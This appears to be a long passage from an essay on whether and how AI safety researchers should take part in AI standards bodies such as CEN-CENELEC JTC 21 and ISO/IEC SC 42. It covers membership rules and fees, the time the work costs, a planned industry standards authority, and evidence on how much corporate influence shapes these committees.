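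Another suggestion was to create a body solely for AI safety standards, and three leading developers now plan something like it. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American brokers. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026), the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

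*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody has yet said what enforcement powers it would have. The companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

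Safety researchers may get a role in it. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the plan, names Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, as possible scientific advisers. The working group had not formally approached everyone on its list and was undecided about whether the authority should run its own tests alongside CAISI's.

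Such a body would answer two of the complaints about formal committees, since the leading developers would take part and frontier safety would be the whole agenda. But the companies would be setting rules for themselves with no regulator above them, whereas FINRA works under a federal regulator. 李 reports that the working group does not expect to cover Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of assessments, and that some people fear the authority will become a barrier to competitors. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, an earlier industry group, doubted that organisations of this kind solve the problem, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new institution to answer public concern about a risk.

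### Distraction, delay and false credibility

Other sceptics object to the work itself, whichever institution does it. Their bluntest objection is that safety may need measures that no standard can contain. A standard can require a developer to test a model, record the results and name the person responsible, but it cannot ban training the model. If safety depends on an enforced limit on training, or on a scientific discovery that nobody has made, months spent on a retesting clause are wasted.

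Enforced limits would need technical definitions too. A treaty that banned training above some level of capability would have to define how to measure capability, and Cihon wanted common measurements partly for that purpose. There is also plenty of precedent for using standards, which Mueller (2026) describes as the dominant means of governing digital technologies, from the internet to encryption. However, the internet is a weak precedent for safety, because its companies had to follow common standards to connect at all.

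The political demand for safety standards may also be falling. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) observes that policymakers in the United States, the EU, the UK and Australia are shifting their focus from harm to productivity and innovation, while still managing risk. If committees follow, a safety researcher could spend much of their time on texts that help companies deploy AI smoothly, which may be useful but is not why they joined.

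A second objection is that compliance may slow careful developers more than careless ones. Suppose a careful developer is six months ahead of a careless rival, and following a voluntary standard delays each of its releases by two months while the rival ignores the standard. After three releases the lead is gone, along with any time the careful developer would have used for safety work. This could plausibly happen whenever compliance is optional and time-consuming.

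The result changes if the law gives both companies a strong reason to comply. The careless one has more to change, while the careful one may already do most of what the standard requires and mainly has to document it. So the objection applies more to burdensome voluntary standards, and to paperwork that improves nothing, than to standards in general. Roberts and Ziosi point to Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business as early users of ISO/IEC 42001, but a certificate doesn't show whether getting certified delayed a model.

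There is some evidence that voluntary precautions do not last. WKNO's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that an outside review found the leading companies had quietly backed away from some safety protocols. This is what one would expect if careful companies drop expensive practices that their rivals avoid, and it is a reason to want rules that a company cannot quietly drop.

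A stronger objection is that researchers' participation can give a weak standard false credibility. If a researcher argues for a strong clause and loses, the committee can still publish a weak standard, and a company can say that safety experts helped write it. Vague language makes this easier, since nearly everyone can support "risk management" or "third-party audits" when the text doesn't specify what the auditor must examine. Because European drafts are confidential, outsiders may never learn which clause the committee rejected.

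Joanna Bryson studies AI ethics and regulation, and co-wrote a much-cited 2017 article on standardising ethical design. In *More Skeptical About Standards (and value-aligned design and AI non-exceptionalism)*, Bryson (2023) raises a related worry that standards are "too much used for regulatory capture and interference". The complaint concerns AI regulation in general, so it supports the sceptics only indirectly on frontier risk. Bryson is also hopeful about Europe, and ends the post by praising Hallensleben, the chair of JTC 21, and predicting that "probably something good will come out".

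If companies do use standards to capture regulation, independent experts make this easier by leaving, but they may make the capture look more respectable if they stay and never change anything. Which effect is larger depends on how much credibility a researcher adds. A researcher probably adds little to ISO's, since Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said the formal bodies already have a strong reputation with governments and industry. A harmonised standard also gets its legal effect from the Commission's citation, regardless of who attended the meetings.

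A new industry body has no such reputation, and well-known safety researchers could lend it one. The risk of false credibility is therefore greater at the planned Standards Authority than at a national mirror committee, which counts against recommending industry bodies as the better use of a researcher's time.

A researcher who joins a committee can also still criticize the standards it publishes, and a member's criticism may carry more weight than an outsider's. In openDemocracy's *Industry standards won't give artificial intelligence a conscience*, Marc Böhlen explains why universal benchmarks for ethical AI will not work, while belonging to the team that was developing them. But this only works if the researcher is willing to annoy colleagues whose votes may matter on the next draft.

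### Other uses of the same time

Even if committee work does some good, the same effort might do more elsewhere. Besides spending hours in meetings, researchers have to learn the process, and one of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought a newcomer would need over 18 months to become comfortable with it. Four alternatives come up most often.

**Evaluation research** is the best use of time for people who can do it well. NIST notes that a formal standard typically needs foundational technical work first, and for severe risks much of that work is missing. Research can also reach the leading developers directly. METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published one, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. However, each company writes its own policy and can weaken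 it later.

**Work at a safety institute** uses the same skills, has a government's backing, and comes with a salary. Standards can later draw on an institute's methods. The drawback is that politicians set the institute's priorities, and a researcher there may have no say over whether standards are part of the job.

The Code of Practice, which covers general-purpose models, is the more direct route for a researcher interested only in frontier developers in Europe. It is already in use, so the remaining work is to interpret it, check how companies apply it and prepare better text for a revision. Good evaluation methods would help with all three tasks too.

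**Industry forums** bring researchers closest to the people who build frontier models, and can produce guidance quickly. They may also lead to laws. Tech Policy Press' *Industry AI “Standards” May Be a Good Band-Aid* gives the example of social media, where platforms often adopted each other's practices and some countries later made such measures compulsory. Facebook and Instagram, for instance, copied Twitter's account verification marks. The article still recommends enforceable standards in the long run, because a forum's members can ignore its advice.

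The best choice depends heavily on the person. Someone who can invent a convincing test for deception in AI systems should probably do that, since few others can and every institution on this list would use the result. Someone with years of experience in safety engineering may be much harder to replace on a committee deciding what "acceptable risk" means than on a research team. Committee work also looks better for people who can do it part-time alongside related research, because what they learn from each is useful in the other.

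Some researchers have already combined work on formal standards with work on frontier safety frameworks. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares frontier safety frameworks with international risk management standards and identifies where they agree and differ. Ziosi had argued months earlier that formal bodies should leave the leading edge to others, while co-author Koen Holtman has defended standards work from inside JTC 21. A committee would need this kind of comparison to decide which frontier practices are settled enough to standardise.

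## How to join a committee and what it costs

Most researchers will start on their own country's mirror committee, as Cihon advised, and seek a working-group nomination later. Admission rules and fees vary by country.

### Applying to a national committee

In the United States, researchers apply to INCITS, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards, which runs INCITS/AI. In 2019, Cihon reported that any US national could join if the committee's work materially affected them. INCITS has since published fuller rules for another of its committees, which covers digital product passports (electronic records about a product). Those rules are a good guide to what to expect, though the terms for INCITS/AI may differ.

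Under the rules in INCITS's *DPP Membership*, the sister committee is open to US-based companies and organisations, US branches of foreign companies, government bodies, and individual US citizens or permanent residents. Applicants explain their direct interest in the work, say which interest group they belong to, and choose a voting or observer seat. An organisation names one main representative and can add an alternate.

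INCITS's *DPP Membership Fees* lists fees of $2,500 for universities, research institutions and non-profits, $8,500 for companies with revenue above $10 million, and $5,000 for smaller companies and trade unions. Any organisation can ask in writing for a full or partial waiver, and INCITS keeps the request confidential. For INCITS/AI itself, Cihon found annual fees of several hundred to several thousand dollars in 2019. A small non-profit should ask for the current fee and a waiver at the same time.

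INCITS/AI members decide how much to do, which INCITS says can range from monitoring the work to commenting on drafts. Any member can attend SC 42's international meetings. A new INCITS project on frontier AI is an obvious place for safety researchers to start, since ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) invited academics and civil society to contribute to it.

The British committee, ART/1, covers both SC 42 and JTC 21 and also produces national standards, according to BSI's *ART/1*, so a British researcher needs to join only one committee to follow both. ART/1 had 118 experts when BSI (2023) described its membership, and no category of member made up more than about a quarter of them. The categories included non-profits and individual experts, so an applicant does not necessarily need a company's backing. Industry recruits openly for these seats. The trade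 association techUK (2022), for example, listed ART/1 in a notice of committees it wanted more of its members to join. AI safety organisations could easily send their own staff a similar notice.

Germany has a more formal procedure. DIN and its electrotechnical counterpart, DKE, run the AI committee jointly. DIN's *1 … 2 … 3 … dabei!*, a guide for newcomers, explains that the organisation sending an expert must first sign a form authorising them to make decisions on its behalf. Decisions on standards can have large economic consequences, and a member without that authority would disrupt the work. The expert then signs over to DIN the rights to use the text they help write, though they remain one of its authors. Academics who hope to publish the same material elsewhere should read the terms of that transfer carefully.

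DIN also charges for committee seats. The basic contribution was €1,320 in 2025, but small organisations could pay less by joining DIN itself. According to a DIN brochure, membership for companies with up to 2,000 staff has included one expert's work on two committees since 2025. Membership in 2025 cost €309 for a self-employed person working alone, €400 for an organisation with two to ten staff and, by DIN's formula, about €546 for an institute with 30 staff.

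Members of German committees must pay even if they have no vote, according to DIN's revised funding model, *Angepasstes Finanzierungsmodell* (2024). Guests pay nothing while they wait for the committee to admit them. DIN does not charge for nominating someone to a European or international working group, but that person still pays for the seat on the German mirror committee.

In France, the body to contact is AFNOR. Pouget and colleagues note that national committees in Europe typically charge a participation fee. A French researcher should ask AFNOR what a seat costs, whether academics or non-profits pay less, and how its AI commission chooses working-group experts. These questions are worth asking in any country, because a cheap seat is of limited use to someone who wants to draft text but is unlikely to be nominated to a working group.

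Working groups sometimes advertise for the skills they lack. StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* called for experts on the accuracy and robustness of AI systems to join two JTC 21 working groups that needed help with a draft. A mirror committee may find it easier to nominate a newcomer who answers such a call than one who expresses only a general concern about AI risk.

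### Taking part without a seat

An international organisation with liaison status has no vote, but Cihon explained that in SC 42 it can propose new standards, comment on drafts and send experts to working groups. For a group of safety researchers spread over several countries, this may be better than a single seat on a mirror committee.

However, few such groups would qualify in Europe. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) reports that a liaison organisation must be represented by organisations or businesses, rather than individuals, in at least four CEN-CENELEC member countries. Fewer than a quarter of the civil society groups she surveyed at a workshop met this condition. Her interviewees could name only ForHumanity, an AI auditing group, as a liaison organisation then active in JTC 21.

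As a liaison to SC 42, MLCommons has had its benchmarks cited as examples in two standards on AI testing, and it is contributing to another on what makes a benchmark useful. The citations bring its methods to the attention of companies that use the standards, but do not oblige anyone to run the benchmarks. MLCommons also invites outsiders to join its working group on AI risk and reliability, where they can help develop tests without having to learn ISO's procedures.

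Public comment takes the least time. On BSI's page for *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework*, a proposed standard on keeping logs of what AI systems do, anyone can comment by filling in an online form or emailing a template. The page showed nine comments. Galvagna found that people rarely seemed to use public comment for standards of any kind, so a well-argued comment may stand out.

NIST's "zero drafts" let outsiders contribute before a formal committee has a text at all. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* describes how the pilot works:

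1. NIST chooses a topic and publishes a concept note or outline.
2. It collects written comments and holds discussions with interested groups.
3. It writes a draft and asks for more comments.
4. It submits the revised text to a standards body through the usual channels.

NIST has taken up two of the four topics it first offered: documenting datasets and models, and testing and evaluating AI. The second is closer to safety researchers' concerns. By March 2026, NIST was turning its outlines into full text. People can comment by email or at listening sessions that outside organisations arrange. Once the draft reaches a committee, its members can still change anything in it, so a researcher who cares about a particular passage may need an ally on the committee.

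The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative, has run a similar pilot in which it collects comments on drafts from a wider group of people and passes them to the committees. Roberts and Ziosi reported that some civil society representatives doubted the value of both pilots because they thought only full participation would bring real influence. That seems too pessimistic about zero drafts, where outsiders can shape the text before companies and countries have settled on their positions, but fairer about comments on a nearly finished draft.

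Researchers can also work through the bodies that EU law already includes in standard-setting. The Commission funds one European organisation each for consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses. An AI safety group fits none of these categories, but Galvagna notes that the consumer body, ANEC, and the trade union body, ETUC, help outside specialists contribute. Both bodies could use more outside help. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC once asked a coalition of fifteen organisations working on AI policy how to reword vague requirements, and none replied.

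The AI Standards Lab has advertised for volunteers to turn safety research into text that committees can use. Its advertisement, *Research Volunteers*, lists two to five hours a week for reviewing contributions and five to ten for writing one. Authors need a basic knowledge of AI and of safety or quality engineering, but need not be experts in the research they are adapting. The lab says the work could lead to joining a formal committee, and volunteering would also let people find out whether they enjoy this kind of writing without much commitment. The advertisement has no date, so anyone interested should first ask whether the lab still needs volunteers.

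### What members agree to

Most committee work is unpaid. Participants in JTC 21 must keep ongoing discussions confidential, as well as unfinished drafts. Even the ETUC newsletter on the committee's work refers readers to their national body for details of a project.

AI safety researchers are used to posting drafts online and asking for criticism, but committee members cannot do this with a draft standard. A member who is unsure about a clause on testing, for example, cannot publish it and ask which loopholes other people see. They can still discuss the general problem, such as how to tell whether a model recognises a test, and bring what they learn back to the committee. They can also encourage colleagues to join, so that more people are allowed to read the draft.

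JTC 21's experts have a duty to put the European community ahead of their sponsors, whether the sponsor is a safety charity or a software company. In Germany, the same person may face a different expectation on the mirror committee, where DIN wants someone with the authority to make decisions for the organisation that sent them. A researcher should explain both expectations to an employer before asking for a signature, because the employer may be paying for someone who will sometimes argue against its interests.

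### Time and money

Influence in a standards body requires technical expertise, money, timely information and knowledge of the institution, according to Cihon, who adapted the list from work by the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli. Safety researchers may already have the expertise, and membership provides much of the information. Large laboratories have the money, but an academic or a small non-profit may not. Knowledge of the institution takes the longest to acquire.

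One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated a learning period of over 18 months, and another said civil society experts struggle to find five hours a week for committee work. A researcher who did spend five hours a week would put in about 390 hours over 18 months, or nearly ten full-time weeks, before feeling at home. If an hour of their time is worth €40, that comes to €15,600, many times the cost of joining DIN.

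This figure is rough because it comes from one interviewee, who estimated a period of time rather than a number of hours. Someone who follows a single standard may need far fewer hours. Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented ETUC in JTC 21, told Galvagna that each standard took between two and ten hours a month for meetings, reading and comments. Over 18 months, that is 36 to 180 hours. The busiest period comes when the group is resolving comments, and a researcher who has run out of time by then will miss the most important decisions.

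Saint-Aubin and David Filip, another participant in JTC 21's work, said that a European or international standard generally takes two to five years, and that standards in new fields such as AI take closer to five. A six-month fellowship could fund a useful contribution to a draft, but probably not the work of seeing it through to publication.

The European Commission funds StandICT, a programme that gives grants to experts who work on standards, including as members of national delegations. StandICT.eu's *Expert contribution on Artificial Intelligence at CEN/CENELEC JTC21* describes a fellowship from the programme's seventh open call for work on two AI Act standards, one on risk management and one on cybersecurity. Because the money depends on these calls, a researcher should confirm that a new one is open before planning around it.

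Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees wanted small, focused grants that continue from year to year, and said few existed. A funder worried about frontier risk could fill this gap at modest cost by paying for part of a researcher's week over several years. Training might also shorten the time it takes to learn the process, but interviewees rarely mentioned the standards bodies' existing courses as useful.

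### Advice from participants

A new member first has to decide which project to work on. BSI's page for ART/1 listed 110 in progress, which is too many for anyone to follow. Even organisations with Commission funding cannot cover every working group. Cihon suggested asking whether a topic matters for the safety of advanced AI and whether companies would neglect it on their own. By this test, a standard for self-driving cars is a poor choice, because manufacturers and governments already have strong reasons to get it right.

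The project's stage also matters. BSI listed one document on checking and validating AI systems as already at the approval stage, when little can change. Much better choices for someone joining now are the guidance on the risks of generative AI, which entered drafting in June 2026, and a document on assessing reliability, which BSI listed as starting drafting in October 2026. Saint-Aubin advised starting as early as possible, even though the early stages seem less important, because others disregard the views of people who first appear late.

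A useful comment proposes a change the committee can adopt. When INCITS invited comments on its own procedures, its *Announcements* asked people to use a template and include "actionable proposed changes" with every comment. The same approach works for technical drafts. If the Berlin researcher writes only that the testing clause is too weak, the project editor has to guess what would satisfy them. It is better to identify the clause, supply the missing sentence about retesting after retraining, and explain that new training can change how a system behaves. A colleague who dislikes the sentence can then suggest different wording, such as an exemption for very small updates.

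The researcher should also look for allies before the meeting. NIST lists helping to form coalitions to push back on ill-founded work as one way to get involved. A hospital, an insurer and a consumer group might all want the sentence on retesting for their own reasons, even if they don't share the researcher's worries about frontier AI.

After that, regular attendance matters most. Galvagna interviewed a small group of civil society representatives, whose experiences were consistent. They thought it essential to attend all or nearly all of a working group's meetings to remain credible. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress said that missing even one meeting could leave an inexperienced member confused about the proposal under discussion. Some of ANEC's national counterparts lost their good standing under their standards bodies' rules because they had missed meetings, and the bodies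 then disregarded their contributions.

Few researchers can promise to attend every meeting for several years, so it helps if two colleagues follow the drafts and cover for each other when one is travelling or has a deadline. Where the rules allow an alternate, as they do for INCITS's committee on product passports, the organisation should name one when it applies to join.

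## Whether a few safety experts can change a standard

Safety researchers hold several influential posts in JTC 21 and SC 42 and have written material for committees to use. But there is almost no public evidence that a particular clause in a published standard exists because a safety researcher asked for it.

Holding a post on a committee proves little about a person's influence on the standard, because an editor may spend three years tidying other people's sentences while a member with no title contributes the clause that changes what companies do.

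### SaferAI's three projects

James Gealy leads standards work at the French non-profit SaferAI. He spent fifteen years as an electrical engineer testing and operating spacecraft at Northrop Grumman and Airbus, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026), an introduction to a podcast interview. In that work he managed risk and quality and wrote technical procedures, which was good preparation for a standards committee.

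Gealy has a leading role in three projects.

| Project | Gealy's role | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228, the European standard on AI risk management | Co-leader | Draft issued for enquiry in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming of language models | Editor | In development |
| Safety of AI models, systems and applications, in SC 42 | Leader | Preliminary work item |

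The risk management standard matters most legally because JTC 21 is writing it to support the AI Act. The AI Standards Hub's page on James Gealy lists him as the standard's co-project leader, so he shares responsibility for the drafting with at least one other person.

The document on benchmarking and red teaming is closer to the daily concerns of frontier safety researchers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. The document will be a technical specification. Roberts and Ziosi explain that ISO uses this format when experts have not yet reached technical consensus. In July 2026, ILNAS still listed the document's series as under development.

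The AI safety project is still a preliminary work item, a stage in which a committee explores a subject before countries decide whether to start a standard. The project may never become a standard, but its leader has unusual freedom because nobody has a draft to defend yet.

SaferAI, a small non-profit, leads or edits three projects in two committees, which is impressive because such posts usually go to much larger organisations. When JTC 21 published a list of its work in autumn 2024, it named editors for seven of the ISO/IEC standards on the list, and six of the seven represented companies.

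It is much harder to tell what Gealy has done with these posts. Z/Yen lists the subjects of the interview, such as how frontier models could make cyberattacks worse, but doesn't mention any clause that he got into a draft. The public draft of the risk standard, CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), credits JTC 21 as a whole. Gealy and his colleague Simeon Campos published some of their thinking in the memo they co-wrote with Ziosi and others, which compares frontier safety frameworks and standards. Committee members are free to quote the memo, but that doesn't show that they have used it.

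Working on standards is also Gealy's job. A researcher with only a few spare hours a week probably won't repeat his success, and a funder who wants more people in such posts would likely have to pay salaries.

### The risk catalogue

The text contributed by Koen Holtman and the AI Standards Lab is better documented. After a meeting in Berlin in April 2024, the JTC 21 working group responsible for risk management was close to agreeing on the contents of its standard. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), the plan included a "Risk Catalogue" annex that would list sources of AI risk, the harm each could cause and possible measures against it.

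Holtman, who took part as a Dutch expert, wrote a style guide for people who wanted to contribute entries. Committee members could share the guide with outsiders, although they could not share the drafts. Many researchers could therefore contribute without joining the committee, by writing entries together in the open and having one member submit them.

The lab also produced its own catalogue, *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, by Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, including Holtman. It covers general-purpose AI across the life of a model. The full catalogue is in the public domain, so a committee can copy from it without asking permission.

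Gipiškis and colleagues found a general lack of measures against risks that arise from evaluating models. A developer may run every test it knows, get good results and wrongly conclude that it has dealt with the danger. They also found that many measures were at an early stage, or needed money that a developer might prefer to spend on something else. A committee member could use these findings to argue against treating a good test score as proof of safety.

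ETUC's newsletter (2025) reported in December that the working group had set aside the earlier contributions to the committee's own annex so that it could finish the main standard sooner. The group planned to start a separate Risk Catalogue project in 2026. By July, ILNAS listed a JTC 21 technical report in development called "Check List for AI Risks Management", which may be the same project under a new name.

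A technical report contains no requirements. Companies will be able to follow the risk management standard without opening the checklist, unless the standard requires them to use it.

It is also unclear how much of the lab's work the group used. ETUC names another source for the annex, PLOT4ai, a library of AI threats designed by the privacy engineer Isabel Barberá. The annex may also include the lab's entries, since Holtman was helping to organise the contributions, but no public document confirms this. The evidence of adoption is better for MLCommons, because two SC 42 standards cite its benchmarks.

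The group postponed the catalogue to save time, and nobody seems to have argued that the entries were wrong. A committee in a hurry can easily drop a long annex, so a researcher who cares most about one item in it would do better to propose that item as a short requirement in the main text.

### What an editor controls

When a project editor proposes answers to the comments on a draft, members who disagree can ask the working group to reconsider. According to ETUC's newsletter (2026), the editor's answers to comments on JTC 21's draft on accuracy and robustness circulated in December 2025. Members had until 27 January to object, and the group went through their requests on 28 and 30 January.

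The editor gains influence from this procedure because the group cannot discuss every comment. JTC 21's standard on quality management drew 1,288 comments at the enquiry, and discussing them all in five eight-hour days would leave less than two minutes for each. The group planned a five-day meeting in London to examine only the requests for reconsideration. If nobody challenges the editor's answer to a comment, it will probably stand.

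Suppose that, in their comments, the Berlin researcher asks for new tests whenever a company retrains its system and a developer asks the group to delete the testing clause. The editor could propose that companies repeat the tests after any change likely to affect a risk they have identified. If both sides accept this, the sentence goes into the draft. An editor who understands frontier models would also know that a system can become more dangerous without retraining, for example when its developer gives it access to new tools. The phrase "any change" would cover that case, unlike the researcher's original wording.

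An editor cannot insist on a sentence that others strongly oppose. By December 2025, the group working on the risk management standard had more than 400 requests for reconsideration to review. The group's convenor, who decides whether it has reached consensus, comes from Small Business Standards, which represents small firms.

The national bodies can reject the whole text, as they did with the quality management standard in January 2026. Too few countries voted for the draft, and those that did represented too small a share of the population. The editor then proposed answers to all 1,288 comments, and so kept a good deal of control over the revision even after the rejection.

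The European Commission can review drafts more strictly than the members do. When it reviewed the draft standard on AI cybersecurity, it listed so many necessary improvements that the drafters began a comprehensive rewrite. The Commission told the European Ombudsman that its reviewers look for requirements that leave no room for arbitrary choices and tests that other people can reproduce.

These criteria favour safety researchers who can describe a method precisely over those whose best method is to have experienced people study the model and form a judgement. Relying on expert judgement in this way is still common in work on severe risks.

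Editors also depend on their colleagues' goodwill. An editor who slanted every answer towards their own organisation's policy would probably face more challenges and get less done. Editors have the most freedom over wording, definitions and problems nobody else has noticed, and much less over clauses that would cost companies a lot of money, because the companies will notice.

### Companies' numbers and hours

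The most detailed evidence on company influence comes from *Bias baked in*, a 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of JTC 21's members, so the investigators searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee. They added others named as members in posts or conference profiles, and interviewed more than ten people active in European AI standards.

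Of the 143 members in the sample, 54 represented companies and 24 represented consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft and IBM each had four current employees in the sample, Amazon had two, and Google had at least one.

This method misses many people. CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* puts the committee at more than 300 experts, so the sample may cover less than half of them. The true share of companies and consultancies may also be somewhat lower than in the sample, because consultants can attract clients by mentioning their membership online, while ministry officials have little to gain from doing so. The investigators, however, saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

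The companies also want different things. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European firms, including Philips and DEKRA. DEKRA earns money by testing and inspecting products, so it might welcome a testing requirement that a software company would resist.

Some national bodies publish the membership of their mirror committees, which makes counts of their members more reliable. In France, companies held more than half the places and civil society 4%. In the Netherlands, companies held 30 of 52 places. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 89 members on the British committee, more than half of them from industry and two from civil society. In BSI's own figures from 2023, no category exceeded about a quarter. That can be consistent with an industry majority, because several categories of business can add up to more than half.

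The time experts can spend on standards may matter more than how many experts there are. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees contrasted well-paid company experts who spend 80 hours a week on standards with civil society experts who struggle to find five. In *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis based partly on interviews with JTC 21 experts, Gornet (2025) found that people from large companies tended to work in teams. Academics and civil society experts were often frustrated because they lacked the time and money to do the work properly.

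A researcher with five hours a week can still follow one or two standards closely, if each takes up to ten hours a month, as ETUC's former representative estimated. The main disadvantage is that someone working alone will miss most of what a company's team can cover. The team can read every draft, notice when a weak definition spreads from one to another, and talk to its allies before the meeting.

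Large companies can also join the mirror committee of every country where they have an office. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points and all turned out to have the same line manager.

Under the definition of consensus, this should not help the company, because seven colleagues still represent one interest. But speakers at JTC 21 meetings give only their name and country, so a convenor may not know they are colleagues. In SC 42, where every country's vote has equal weight, Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said companies used the same approach to influence several countries' positions.

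SC 42 looks harder for outsiders in other ways too. At the time of the investigation, a Huawei vice-president chaired it, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA were among the convenors of its working groups. Several people who knew both committees thought JTC 21 was more diverse. Even so, Gealy leads two projects in SC 42.

However, the companies that dominate the committees are not always those that build frontier models. Roberts and Ziosi heard that OpenAI, among others, was largely absent. The strongest resistance to a safety researcher may come from companies that mainly want to keep compliance cheap and have no particular view on frontier risk. Some of these companies buy models from frontier developers and might support a clause that requires developers to tell customers more about their tests.

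### Room for a competent newcomer

In the same investigation, an officer on one national AI committee estimated that about twenty people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards. If that is typical, a researcher who drafts good text could quickly become one of the more important members, even on a committee with a hundred listed members.

For *A peek into European standards making for AI* (2024), Gornet and Herman attended JTC 21 meetings and interviewed 16 experts. The experts disagreed about much but agreed that too few people were working on AI standards. At the Copenhagen meeting in November 2025, the European Commission's representatives blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise.

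Getting started can still be slow. An expert from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that it took nine months to get access to the documents. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time, explained that companies gain an advantage at the start of a project, when the group often has an empty page and asks for contributions. A company can submit its internal policy, and the closer the standard stays to that policy, the less the company has to change.

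Safety researchers can copy this method by bringing the group a well-written draft to edit, such as a procedure for deciding when to repeat a dangerous-capability test. If they bring only a list of worries, they leave the writing to someone else.

Camille Dornier followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC until shortly before the investigation. She saw more participation in AI standards than usual but was unsure whether it would have any effect, and thought this would become clear only after the votes. Other civil society members said they were making a positive difference in the working groups. They may be right, but they had an obvious interest in thinking so, and the investigation does not identify any clause they changed.

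### Replies from the Commission and the standards bodies

In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the minutes of their meetings, make consultants disclose their clients, and improve the balance of interests. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

In its reply to the inquiry, the European Commission defended the role of industry, saying that companies have much of the technical knowledge that standards require and will be the main users of the standards. The Commission also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, arguing that this would exclude any company that provides AI systems.

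In its reply, the Commission disputes the claim that companies dominate JTC 21, citing a survey of the committee's members. It says civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. This is hard to reconcile with the Commission's earlier statement to Corporate Europe Observatory that industry still represented the majority.

The survey is weaker evidence than the Commission suggests. ETUC, which leads the group that ran it, reports 146 responses from 195 eligible people and warns that the responses may not be representative. If just over half of those who replied came from outside industry and all the others worked in industry, the share from outside industry would be about 38% of all 195. The survey and the LinkedIn count may also classify the same person differently, because a self-employed consultant could choose "independent"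 in the survey and appear under consultancies in the LinkedIn count.

Companies are probably the largest group, but whether they form a majority depends on how one classifies consultants. The answer matters less for frontier risk than it seems. In an earlier letter, the European Commission (2025) named ANEC, ETUC, 5Rights, Equinet and Algorithm Audit as examples of active organisations with expertise in fundamental rights. These groups know about consumers, workers, children, discrimination and algorithms. A committee could draw half its members from such groups and still have nobody who has tested a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

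The Commission attached a separate reply from CEN and CENELEC. They pointed out that anyone can comment during the public enquiry, and said they had done more to inform the public about AI than was usual for other standards. Their examples included a website for JTC 21 and ETUC's newsletter, which had about 500 subscribers.

JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben, conceded to Corporate Europe Observatory that large corporations typically have more resources than non-profits, even when the non-profits mobilise everything they can. He also said that global players want European standards to stay close to international ones, and that many participants prefer best practice to enforceable requirements.

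Anjinho was not satisfied on transparency. In an April 2026 letter, the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she thanked the Commission for explaining its role and its efforts at inclusion. She also asked for her team to meet Commission staff before 16 June to discuss whether the Commission had the legal means to make the standards bodies more open.

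### Two defeats for the larger companies

Company influence has not always decided the result. An expert who worked in both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory of a "big push" from the United States and large technology companies to use ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard. A Microsoft employee had edited ISO/IEC 42001 and was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management item.

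Other experts objected that the international standard covers an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act regulates products. After a long argument, the group agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted European law and write the rest from scratch. The dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year, but JTC 21 eventually produced a separate European standard, EN 18286, even though the side favouring the international standard had led the drafting in both committees.

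The other dispute was over the meaning of "risk". The Commission explained to Corporate Europe Observatory that in ISO/IEC 42001 the word refers to risks to the organisation. The AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the organisational definition, a company could weigh the chance of hurting someone against the chance of losing profit.

According to the same expert, nobody had challenged this in SC 42 until JTC 21 had to write standards for a law. In September 2024, ETUC reported that JTC 21 had declined to develop its risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC. One well-informed objector in SC 42 might have raised the problem years earlier, but would have found it harder to win the argument without the law.

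These two disputes are the best public examples of arguments prevailing even though companies had more representatives. In both, the critics could point to the text of the AI Act, and everyone knew that the Commission might refuse to cite a standard that ignored it. A researcher who wants a clause on severe risk should therefore look for a duty in the law that the draft fails to cover. The law offers much less support for a request that a standard for hiring software include a test of whether a model would resist shutdown.

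### Tracing a change from outside

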